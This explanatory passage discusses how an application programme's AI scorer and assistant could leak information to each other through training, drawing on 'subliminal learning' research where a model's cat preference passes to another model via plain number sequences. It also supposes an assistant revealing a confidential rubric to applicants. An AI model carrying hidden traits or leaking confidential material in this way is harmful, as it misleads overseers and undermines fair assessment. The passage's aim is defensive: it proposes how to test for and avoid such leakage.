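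Training can carry information between the instances even if no stored text enters a request. OpenAI doesn't train on text from its developer interface without explicit consent, so the likelier risk is that the programme trains a model itself. If it trained next year's scorer on this year's chats and awards, the scorer could learn that applicants with a certain writing style tend to ask for extensions. An assistant trained on scored essays could also learn what the rubric rewards and reveal it in its advice to applicants.

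Removing obvious references to a trait from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which researchers tell one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model on those numbers, which never mention cats. The second model sometimes becomes fond of cats too, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with a pun on "purr". Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, in GPT-4.1 models, and in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

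How widely the effect applies is disputed. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, a programme could avoid the risk by choosing another training method. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains the results on its models. A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a confidential rubric, so the experiment doesn't show that a detailed document could pass between models in the same way.

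A replay test would not reveal any of this, because both runs use the same trained weights, so anything the scorer learned from last year's chats affects both equally. To detect the effect, the programme would have to train one scorer with the chats and one without, then compare their marks on the same essays. It would be much easier to leave the chats out of the scorer's training data, and the rubric and scores out of the assistant's.
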